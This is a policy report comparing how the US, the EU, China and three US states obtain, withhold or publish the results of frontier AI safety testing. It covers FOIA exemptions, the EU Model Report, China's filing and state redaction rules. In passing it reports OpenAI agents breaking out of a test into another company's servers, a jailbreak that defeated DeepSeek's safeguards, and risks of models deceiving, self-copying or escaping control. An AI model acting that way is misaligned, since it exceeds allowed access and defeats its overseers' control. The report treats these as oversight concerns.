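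The public knows about the framework from people who were briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, it defines a covered model as a closed model (one that outsiders can't download) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would review it, and they asked for models as close to release as possible.

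The order bases coverage on a measured level of hacking skill, while the definition reported in these accounts could include a model that is dangerous for other reasons, such as help with biological weapons. The framework may refer to the classified threshold elsewhere. If it doesn't, a company can't tell from the definition whether its model is covered. One source told Axios that officials were in effect relying on developers to know what they meant.

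The accounts also leave it unclear whose access the framework restricts. Axios wrote that "employees" would have limited access to the model during the review. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the review could reduce the risk from a company's internal use of an unreleased model, but could also stop the company's red team from working on the model for up to a month before launch.

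### CAISI stops publishing

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out the new order, according to the Hindustan Times. The same report says White House officials had also ordered the removal of the May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI.

Control over testing may have been a motive as well as secrecy. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security agencies to have more influence over testing, and some officials thought that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to protect CAISI's role. A presidential memorandum on AI and national security that month also left CAISI out of a section on AI threats. Officials who wanted control had a reason to stop the reports even if the contents were harmless, because a civilian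 agency that publishes its own findings is harder to sideline.

The agencies met their 1 August deadline for the framework, but AP reported that CAISI was still not publishing in November. The two July reports on Chinese models show that the administration could make exceptions when it wanted to, although an official could argue that carrying out an order takes longer than writing a framework.

AP also found that the centre had no permanent leader. In April the administration had hired a director and fired him within days, his replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was acting director. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

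Critics worry that political staff could now change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the arrangement think being closer to the president could bring the centre needed attention and money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about the centre and pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. AP found no evidence that anyone had altered a result, but an informal arrangement makes that difficult to check because there may be no written rule on who can approve or reject a finding.

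### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The public can challenge this secrecy through FOIA. On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the companies taking part, the terms and the legal authority. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the White House launched in July to help government and industry coordinate fixes for software flaws. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold. It sued after the agencies had produced nothing by 1 September.

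The White House science office soon released 132 pages. Officials had redacted nearly everything except some names, which showed that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of records. The government declined to produce key documents despite an agreement the two sides had made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 60 pages it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report on a little-known website, describes the accompanying index, which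 lists each record and the reason for withholding it:

| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The dates show that officials were already clearing partners to receive a model five weeks before they finished the framework. That fits the accounts of Mythos 5 and OpenAI in June.

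**Exemption 1** covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. A general worry about national security is not enough. According to the letter, disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", which is close to the standard for Top Secret. That is hard to reconcile with what the White House official told Axios on 3 August, and with the meeting on 4 August, where everyone who saw the document needed a clearance if it was already classified. Officials may have classified it later. The 2009 order lets them do so even after a FOIA request, but only one document at a time and under the direction of a senior official.

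**Exemption 3** covers information that another law keeps secret. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects cyber threat warnings and defensive measures that companies share with it. An email based on a company's submission might qualify. The framework is less likely to qualify, because the government wrote it and gave it to the companies, although parts of it could describe protected measures.

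**Exemption 4** protects confidential commercial information. The government argues that it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This is its most convincing ground, since companies normally keep such lists private and an adversary might want to know who holds an unreleased hacking model. But the exemption doesn't obviously cover the criteria for choosing partners, which the government could release without naming any of them.

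**Exemption 5** protects private discussions within government, including legal advice and advice to the president. It suits the draft order well, but the argument for applying it to the framework as internal deliberation looks weak, because the framework is a finished document that officials showed to outsiders. The government can still invoke the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because the White House had circulated it widely within the government.

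FOIA also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The letter claims that no part can be separated. Yet Axios reports that the framework contains a statement that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released. Disclosing that statement would be very unlikely to cause grave damage.

In FOIA cases the agency must justify its refusal and the judge considers the question afresh, as the U.S. District Court in Colorado explained in an unrelated case. In practice, judges usually accept a detailed and plausible explanation when national security is involved. Protect Democracy is therefore more likely to get parts of the framework than to get the partners' names. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed for its 6 November report.

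### The security case and its critics

The White House argues that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret because national security tests can contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This argument is persuasive for the benchmark, because its tasks could reveal flaws that the NSA knows about and software makers don't. If the threshold became public, a developer could also train a model to score just below it while keeping most of the model's hacking ability. Officials also have good reason not to disclose how they protect the models and files that developers give them.

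The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the rules on who can apply, how long a review takes, and what happens when the government and the developer disagree, because knowing them would help smaller developers far more than a foreign spy. Smaller developers that the White House didn't invite don't know the terms, and some that release open models don't know whether they could submit one. Nolan reports that they fear customers will prefer closed products that look "government-approved". Open models were exempt in August, but officials told companies that they were considering including them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Developers of open models may therefore have to plan without knowing the rules.

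Critics disagree about what the framework should become. Adam Thierer of R Street fears "de facto licensing" that would be more arbitrary than Biden's approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger rules, objects that a rulebook for protecting the public can't work if only the companies know its contents. Both could be right about the secrecy, since unpublished criteria let officials treat a company too harshly or too gently without anyone noticing. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), published by Protect Democracy, cites the administration's record of retaliating against AI companies. A federal judge has since ruled that the government retaliated unlawfully in a separate dispute over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic.

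Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes that the order gives independent evaluators no apparent role in the benchmark. He doubts that government testers can keep up alone and warns that outside testers have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. Protect Democracy adds in its complaint that independent evaluators can't tell whether the government tests for the failure seen in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's servers. They may spend months repeating the government's work or wrongly assume that officials have covered a risk.

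Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that people can see and question its work. According to Protect Democracy, Congress had not seen the framework's rules by September either. Classification alone can't explain that, because members of Congress don't need a security clearance to read classified documents, and their committees regularly hear secret evidence in closed sessions.

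## Confidential reports to a regulator in the European Union and China

The European Union and China both require developers to test certain AI products and let a regulator see the results. In Europe the public gets only a summary, which a company can sometimes skip, and in China it gets only an entry in a list of approved services. The European testing rules are mostly about whether a model could help cause a disaster, while the Chinese rules are mostly about whether a chatbot produces forbidden content.

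### Testing duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is above the European threshold but was well below the American one.

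The experts who drafted the EU's guidance on these duties assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the fixed threshold within a few years and asked the European Commission to update the threshold.

The main duty is in *Article 55* (Future of Life Institute copy), which requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". This closes the biggest gap in Biden's order, which covered only the results of tests that a company had chosen to run. If a model poses a biological weapons risk, its developer in Europe can't avoid reporting on that risk by never testing for it.

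Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to describe in detail how the developer evaluated the model, including the criteria, metrics and results. If the developer's own staff or outsiders red-teamed the model, the documentation must also describe in detail how the developer arranged the testing. The annex doesn't mention prompts or transcripts.

Article 53 requires the developer to keep this documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request. The Act alone therefore doesn't require developers to send red-team results to officials unasked, but companies can choose to sign a separate document that does.

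### The Model Report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic-risk models. A company that signs it promises to send the AI Office a Model Report on each such model without waiting for a request. On testing, the report must include:

- all evaluation results that help explain the model's systemic risks, with the tasks, the scoring and the methods used to draw out the model's best performance
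- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any individual log that materially affects the understanding of a risk
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model performing at its full ability
- every safeguard and its limitations
- available reports from outside testers, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow
- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold

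The company must cover four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for others.

In the hypothetical hacking test, the developer would have to report much more than its verdict. The rerun with a larger token budget, where the model succeeded in 54% of attempts, is clearly relevant. The Code calls for a comparison of scores across test settings, and for tests that match the skill and effort of the attackers a company is worried about. A company that kept the smaller budget in its rule would have to explain why real attackers would stop at that budget.

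Five samples are not many. In the same hypothetical case, 20 of 500 harmful requests got past the safeguards. If the company draws five of those 500 exchanges at random, the chance that all five show the safeguards working is:

480/500 × 479/499 × 478/498 × 477/497 × 476/496 ≈ 81%

An official would need about 70 random samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The Code partly makes up for this by letting the AI Office ask for a larger sample. The jailbreak that let 58% of requests through would probably have to be in the report anyway, because it matters for assessing the safeguards. The working exploit would reach the AI Office only if it turned up in a sample or if the company's conclusions depended on it.

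The Code also requires qualified, independent evaluators to test the model, unless it is no riskier than a model already assessed or the company looked for evaluators early but found none. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests, which should make rushed testing before a launch less common.

### What a company may remove, and when the report is due

A signatory must give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security laws require, so it cannot redact information to protect commercial secrets. Smaller companies may give less detail if they lack the staff.

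The national security exception affects American developers. If the NSA tests a model and classifies the result, the company would have to leave that result out of its report, and the AI Office would judge the model on the rest. The Code contains no instruction to mark the gap or describe what kind of information is missing, so officials might not know that an American agency had found anything.

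| Event | What the AI Office receives | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The company approves its safety framework, the document with its danger thresholds | The full framework | Within five business days; approval must come at least two weeks before launch |
| Launch | The full Model Report | By the launch date |
| Launch, if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith | An interim report, then the full one | Interim report without delay; full report up to 15 business days late |
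| The company updates its report | The updated report | Within five business days of approving it |
| Six months pass, for a company's most capable models | An updated report | Every six months, with exceptions |

Reports of serious incidents have their own timetable, which starts at two days for the worst cases.

The interim report must give the company's reasons for launching and any changes in the wider risk landscape, but it need not include test results. If a company launches a model on 1 April 2027, the AI Office might first see the results on 22 April, three weeks after the public gets the model. That is still earlier than under the proposed American rule, which would have let the company answer questions as late as 15 May. Neither system requires officials to approve the launch.

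The rules are stricter for later changes. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the reasons it gave earlier, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

### The public summary

Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company makes the first judgement on what is necessary. It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it does not have to publish a summary for a model that is similar to or safer than one already assessed. The Code sets no deadline for publication.

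The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the Code doesn't require it to include a score. In the hypothetical case, the developer could write that its model had "substantial but acceptable cyber capabilities" and leave out the figures of 31%, 54% and 58%. Neither permitted reason for removing information fits those figures well, because they wouldn't help an attacker much or reveal how the developer builds its products. But the developer wouldn't need a reason to omit them from a high-level description.

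Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Code doesn't ask a company to weigh its commercial secrets against the benefit to society of publishing them.

Outside researchers may tell the public more than the companies do. After a model launches, the Code requires signatories to give some independent evaluators free access, including to the versions with the fewest safeguards. A company can't delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days (six weeks), unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary. This limit is close to the 45 days that CERT gives software makers. However, the company chooses the evaluators, using criteria that it writes and publishes.

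### How officials must protect the reports

Under *Article 78* of the Act, the European Commission and everyone else who applies the law must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, with special protection for trade secrets, business information and source code. They must also protect national security interests and classified information. The aim, according to *Recital 167*, is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities. The Act also requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, secure it, and delete it when they no longer need it.

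Article 55 expressly applies these protections to trade secrets in the testing documents. Because the law already covers secret results, a developer can't cite secrecy as a reason to withhold them from the AI Office. But Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that trade secrecy claims will make enforcement harder. If a company marks every page "confidential", it becomes slow and legally risky for officials to show the evidence to outside experts or explain publicly why they acted.

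The protection is narrower than under the US Defense Production Act, where a company could keep information from publication just by asking. In Europe it depends more on what the information is. A journalist can also request EU documents under a general access law. Officials may refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, but they must consider whether an overriding public interest favours release. A journalist could make a good public-interest argument for releasing a bare test score from a model already on sale.

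Storing the reports is also a concern here, because if the Code works, one office will hold unredacted accounts of the weaknesses in nearly every frontier model sold in Europe. Companies may send reports through a secure channel chosen by the AI Office or give it a link. The office also needs staff to read the reports. In 2025 the Code's drafters urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and copy UK AISI's faster hiring and higher pay.

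### Signatories and everyone else

The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In July 2025 xAI, now SpaceXAI, agreed to sign only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign the Code.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still test its systemic-risk models and document the tests under the Act. Article 55 also requires it to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, but the Act doesn't define "adequate". In guidelines issued in July 2025, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Arab 48 notes that these duties also apply to such models released under an open licence.

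Signatories promise to send the AI Office a report by launch, while a non-signatory could wait until the office asks for one, so officials have a reason to ask early. The Code makes clear that signing it does not prove that a company obeys the law.

### The first requests for information

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion, compared with $10,000 under the Defense Production Act. Developers of models launched before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

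The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably right, because he is a lawyer who represents developers and he quotes the letters' title.

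The title "Simple request for information" was a little misleading. A company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request about a product built on AI models, but Article 91 of the Act obliges the developer of a model to supply what the Commission asks for. The Commission can fine the developer for an incomplete or misleading answer.

According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after launch. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Arab 48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab 48 may have merged the two sets, because more than 30 developers of systemic-risk models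 would be at least twice as many as the drafters expected.

The Commission has not publicly named the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, didn't identify them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, although she confirmed that leading developers were among them. Withholding the names is somewhat fair, because a request doesn't imply that a company broke the law. But the public can't tell which models the AI Office is examining, or whether the developers' tests satisfied it.

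If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can test a model itself. This would give the AI Office the kind of direct access that CAISI and UK AISI get by agreement, but a developer that refused would risk a fine. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support such testing. It has also opened a whistleblower channel, which the Code's drafters asked for in 2025. Whistleblowers might reveal a bad result that a company left out of its report.

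On 27 November the AI Office announced a workshop for January 2027 on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for a long period with access like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks on what grounds a developer might redact or delay the evaluators' reports, and for how long. It also asks whether a report should indicate what is missing and any effect this has on the conclusions. Such a note would help readers of GAO's chatbot report or of a company's summary. So far these are only questions for discussion.

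### China's assessment before launch

China has required a security assessment for public chatbots since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. The requirement covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which officials interpret broadly to include most general chatbots. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also directs internet censorship.

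The current national standard for the assessment is GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. It grew out of a technical document that a standards committee published in early 2024. The T means the standard is recommended, but a company that ignores it will have trouble completing the filing. The company can do the assessment itself or hire somebody else to do it.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, damaging the country's image or promoting terrorism. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial wrongs such as copying protected work, seven the rights of individuals, and two the accuracy of answers in sensitive uses. The company then writes banks of test questions and draws samples from them:

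| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the service refuse what it should? | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |
| Is the training data acceptable? (human check) | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
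| Is the training data acceptable? (software check) | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The main bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, so the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

The third test ensures that a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, where a cautious developer might block too much. A service may refuse no more than 15 of the 300 questions.

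A sample of 1,000 questions shows fairly reliably how a service would perform on the whole question bank. A service that gave acceptable answers 88% of the time would reach 90% by luck in only about 3% of attempts. The weakness is that the company writes the questions and could make them easy. The questions are also a fixed list, so the test is closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming.

The company files its report with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), along with the test questions, the list of blocked keywords and the rules its workers followed in labelling data. The provincial office checks the file and passes it to the national CAC. Officials also question the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were putting batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects, to models from companies including Alibaba and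 ByteDance. A company that fails has to adjust its service and try again.

Once the filing is complete, the CAC adds the service to a public list with its name, the company, the location, the date and a filing number. The list had 302 services at the end of 2024 and has grown much longer since. It has no scores, so it doesn't show whether a service barely passed or got everything right. The Interim Measures also require officials to protect trade secrets they learn during an assessment, as Article 78 does in Europe.

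### Prohibited content and frontier risks

Most of the Chinese assessment tests safeguards, and none of it measures dangerous capabilities. In the hypothetical case, it would not include the 40 break-in tasks. The refusal test might include a request for malicious code as illegal content, but the CAC would learn nothing about the model's hacking skill even from a perfect score.

CAISI's tests of Chinese models show that satisfying the CAC doesn't necessarily make a model hard to misuse. DeepSeek has to satisfy the CAC because it offers its chatbot to the Chinese public, yet a common jailbreak got its most secure model to answer almost all of CAISI's openly malicious requests. CAISI tested a downloaded copy, and DeepSeek's own service may have filters that block more of these requests. But anyone abroad who wants to misuse the model can download it too.

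Chinese officials have written about more serious dangers. The 2024 technical document told companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. In September 2025 a group of Chinese bodies working under the CAC's guidance released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers weapons and loss of human control at greater length. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

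The framework is guidance. It has no question bank, sample size or pass rate for weapons or loss of control, and it doesn't add either subject to the filing. It probably matters most as a signal of what a later standard might cover. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, voluntarily agreed to red-team their models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, reported tests of frontier models on hacking, biology and several other dangers, and concluded that none had crossed its "red lines". Its researchers published those results by choice, separately from the filing system.

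### The two systems compared

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Preventing large-scale harm, such as biological attacks or loss of control | Keeping prohibited content off public services |
| What the regulator gets | Results, test conditions, sample logs and the company's reasoning | An assessment report, question banks, keyword lists and a service to question |
| When it arrives | By launch, or up to 15 business days later | Before launch |
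| What the public gets | A high-level summary, if necessary | An entry in a list |
| Power over a launch | No approval needed; the Commission can act afterwards | The service can't lawfully open to the public until the filing is complete |

The European regulator gets better evidence about danger, but China's regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has more control over whether a product reaches the public. The CAC formally requires a filing rather than a licence, but a company can't launch its product without completing the filing, so in practice it works mostly like a licence.

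The Commission's powers apply later. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists recalls among the Commission's enforcement actions, and the Act also lets the Commission order a developer to add safeguards or restrict a model. Signatories decide for themselves whether a model's risks are acceptable, and promise not to launch it if they are not.

Acting after a model's release can work if the model runs on the company's own servers, because the company can switch it off everywhere in an hour, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It works badly for a model that people can download. If the AI Office reads an alarming result three weeks after release, it can make the developer take the files down, but thousands of copies will already be on other people's machines. China's advance check doesn't clearly solve this either, because the Interim Measures regulate services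 offered to the public in China, and a laboratory that only posts a model's weights online can argue that it isn't offering a service.

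## Published reports with redactions in California, New York and Illinois

No federal law requires American developers to publish red-team results, so three states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. In these states, the company publishes a report with the redactions the law allows and normally keeps the full version to itself. Under the European Code, by contrast, the regulator gets the full report and the public may get a summary.

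### Who has to report in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Biden's order used the same threshold, but California's total expressly includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other major modifications. A company therefore can't avoid the law by training a model in stages, as it might have under Commerce's proposed rule.

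Most of the duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue (including that of affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with an equally powerful model must publish only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update these definitions.

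A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them and uses outside evaluators. The law doesn't require any particular test, but the company must follow its own framework. Skipping a test for biological weapons therefore breaks the law if the company promised that test in its framework, but may not if the framework was vaguer.

The framework deals with "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow definition. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

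- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out a lot of what red teams look for. It doesn't cover a model that coaches a human hacker, because that model isn't acting without oversight. None of the attack plans that GAO got from four chatbots involved the listed weapons, so a company that obtained the same plans in its own tests would probably have no duty to summarise them. The definition also excludes information that anyone could find in substantially similar form elsewhere.

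### What the public report must contain

A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps the company took to follow the framework. A company can include this information in its system card, the document developers already tend to publish with a new model.

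SB 53 doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be, and it doesn't expressly require scores, token budgets or the evaluators' names. A company could arguably write that an outside firm spent two weeks on its cyber tests without including what the firm concluded.

A separate ban on materially false or misleading statements limits how flattering the summary can be. If the developer in the hypothetical hacking test published "threshold not reached" and left out the rerun that exceeded the threshold, the attorney general could call that misleading. The developer could answer that it had followed its framework and that five tasks prove little. It might win, because the ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

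A company must publish the report when it gives a third party the model to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. It can therefore give CAISI a model to test without publishing a report. If it gives the model to selected banks and power companies to strengthen their defences, it probably has to publish a report then, even if the public doesn't get the model until months later.

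### Confidential summaries of internal use

A company does not have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, unless the company chooses another reasonable schedule and informs the office in writing.

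Lawmakers originally meant the public to see these assessments. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, late amendments made them confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

There is a fairly good case for keeping such an assessment confidential, since it may describe which internal systems the model can reach and how the company monitors it. But staff may use a model for months before its release, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get. SB 53 doesn't require the company to publish even its overall conclusion, which it could do without describing its defences.

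Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries of internal use. The law expressly lets officials pass reports of serious incidents to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but that provision doesn't include the summaries.

### The redaction rule

When a company publishes a document that SB 53 requires, it may make redactions that are necessary for one of five purposes:

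1. to protect its trade secrets
2. to protect its cybersecurity
3. to protect public safety
4. to protect the national security of the United States
5. to comply with another federal or state law

The published version must describe the character of each redaction and the justification for it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. The company must keep the unredacted information for five years.

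The trade-secret ground for redaction is more generous to companies than the Seoul commitments, because it doesn't require them to weigh secrecy against the benefit of disclosure to society. But the duty to mark and explain each redaction is stricter than anything in those commitments. If a company in California removes a result because the NSA has classified it, readers should at least learn that something is missing, unless saying so would reveal a secret.

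Nobody in government checks in advance whether a redaction was necessary. The company doesn't send the state an unredacted copy, so the attorney general would have to demand one in an investigation. Employees are probably the best check. If staff who manage the risk of serious incidents have good reason to believe that their company has broken the law, SB 53 forbids the company to retaliate against them for telling the attorney general.

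*California SB 53* (2025), whose full text is in AGORA, also exempts three kinds of documents from public-records requests: the summaries of internal use, reports of serious incidents and reports from employees. The legislature's stated reason is that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A records request won't produce an unredacted transparency report either, because the state normally doesn't have one.

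### One finding under the rule

Suppose the larger token budget in the hypothetical rerun helped because the developer found a clever way to divide up the work. The developer's engineers run the model for days at a time with the safeguards off, so the larger budget better matches how they use it. The developer decides to include the rerun in its report.

| Part of the finding | Public report | Filed with the state |
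|---|---|---|
| 27 of 50 attempts succeeded | Printed | Nothing |
| How the developer divided up the work | Redacted as a trade secret | Nothing |
| Working exploit for a file-server program | Redacted for public safety | Nothing |
| Whether the model could attack outside systems while engineers use it | Left out, because it concerns internal use | Confidential summary |

The printed passage might read:

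> On a budget of ten million tokens, the model succeeded in 27 of 50 attempts at five expert tasks. [Removed: a testing method that competitors could copy. Trade secret.] One attempt exploited a flaw in a file-server program. [Removed: attack code for software still in use. Public safety.]

None of the five grounds covers the success rate itself, but the developer can withhold it more easily by writing a shorter summary that never mentions the rerun. An omission from the summary isn't a redaction, so the company wouldn't have to mark or justify it. The rule gives readers the most information about companies that already write detailed reports. For the others, the state has to rely on the ban on misleading statements.

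### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version would have required companies to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final law dropped both requirements. It also omits protections for whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

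The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same thresholds, transparency report and redaction rule as SB 53. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Summaries of internal use go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

That office has more power than its Californian counterpart. Companies must file quarterly unless the office agrees to another schedule. The office can pass the summaries to other government bodies, and it can write rules, including additional requirements to report or publish information. It could probably require test scores this way without new legislation.

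The Act's secrecy clause seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts summaries of internal use filed under section 1421 from public-records requests, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A journalist could try to use the mistake to get a summary, though a court would probably follow what lawmakers evidently meant.

### Auditors in Illinois and California

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Much of the rest of the law, including the redaction rule, follows California's, but it also calls for summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format so that others can verify companies' claims more easily.

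The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have relevant expertise, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.

The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company published under the Act. In the hypothetical case, the auditor could read the passage on dividing up the work and probably the record of the rerun. The company can require the auditor to read this material on its premises and keep it confidential, and can restrict note-taking and copying.

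The audit covers compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks, reports and redactions, so an auditor could find that the company had removed a passage without a permitted reason or published a misleading summary. The Act doesn't require the auditor to repeat any tests or decide whether the model is safe. An auditor may correctly find that a company complied with a weak framework.

The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls and explain the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company has to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The company can't redact criticism to avoid embarrassment, and the next year's auditor can check what it removed.

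When state officials ask for access to the audit report, the company can still make the permitted redactions, so an auditor that the company pays may see more than the attorney general does. However, the Act exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from public-records requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps in an investigation.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
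|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Summaries of internal use go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Outsiders with an express right to unredacted reports | None | None | The auditor |
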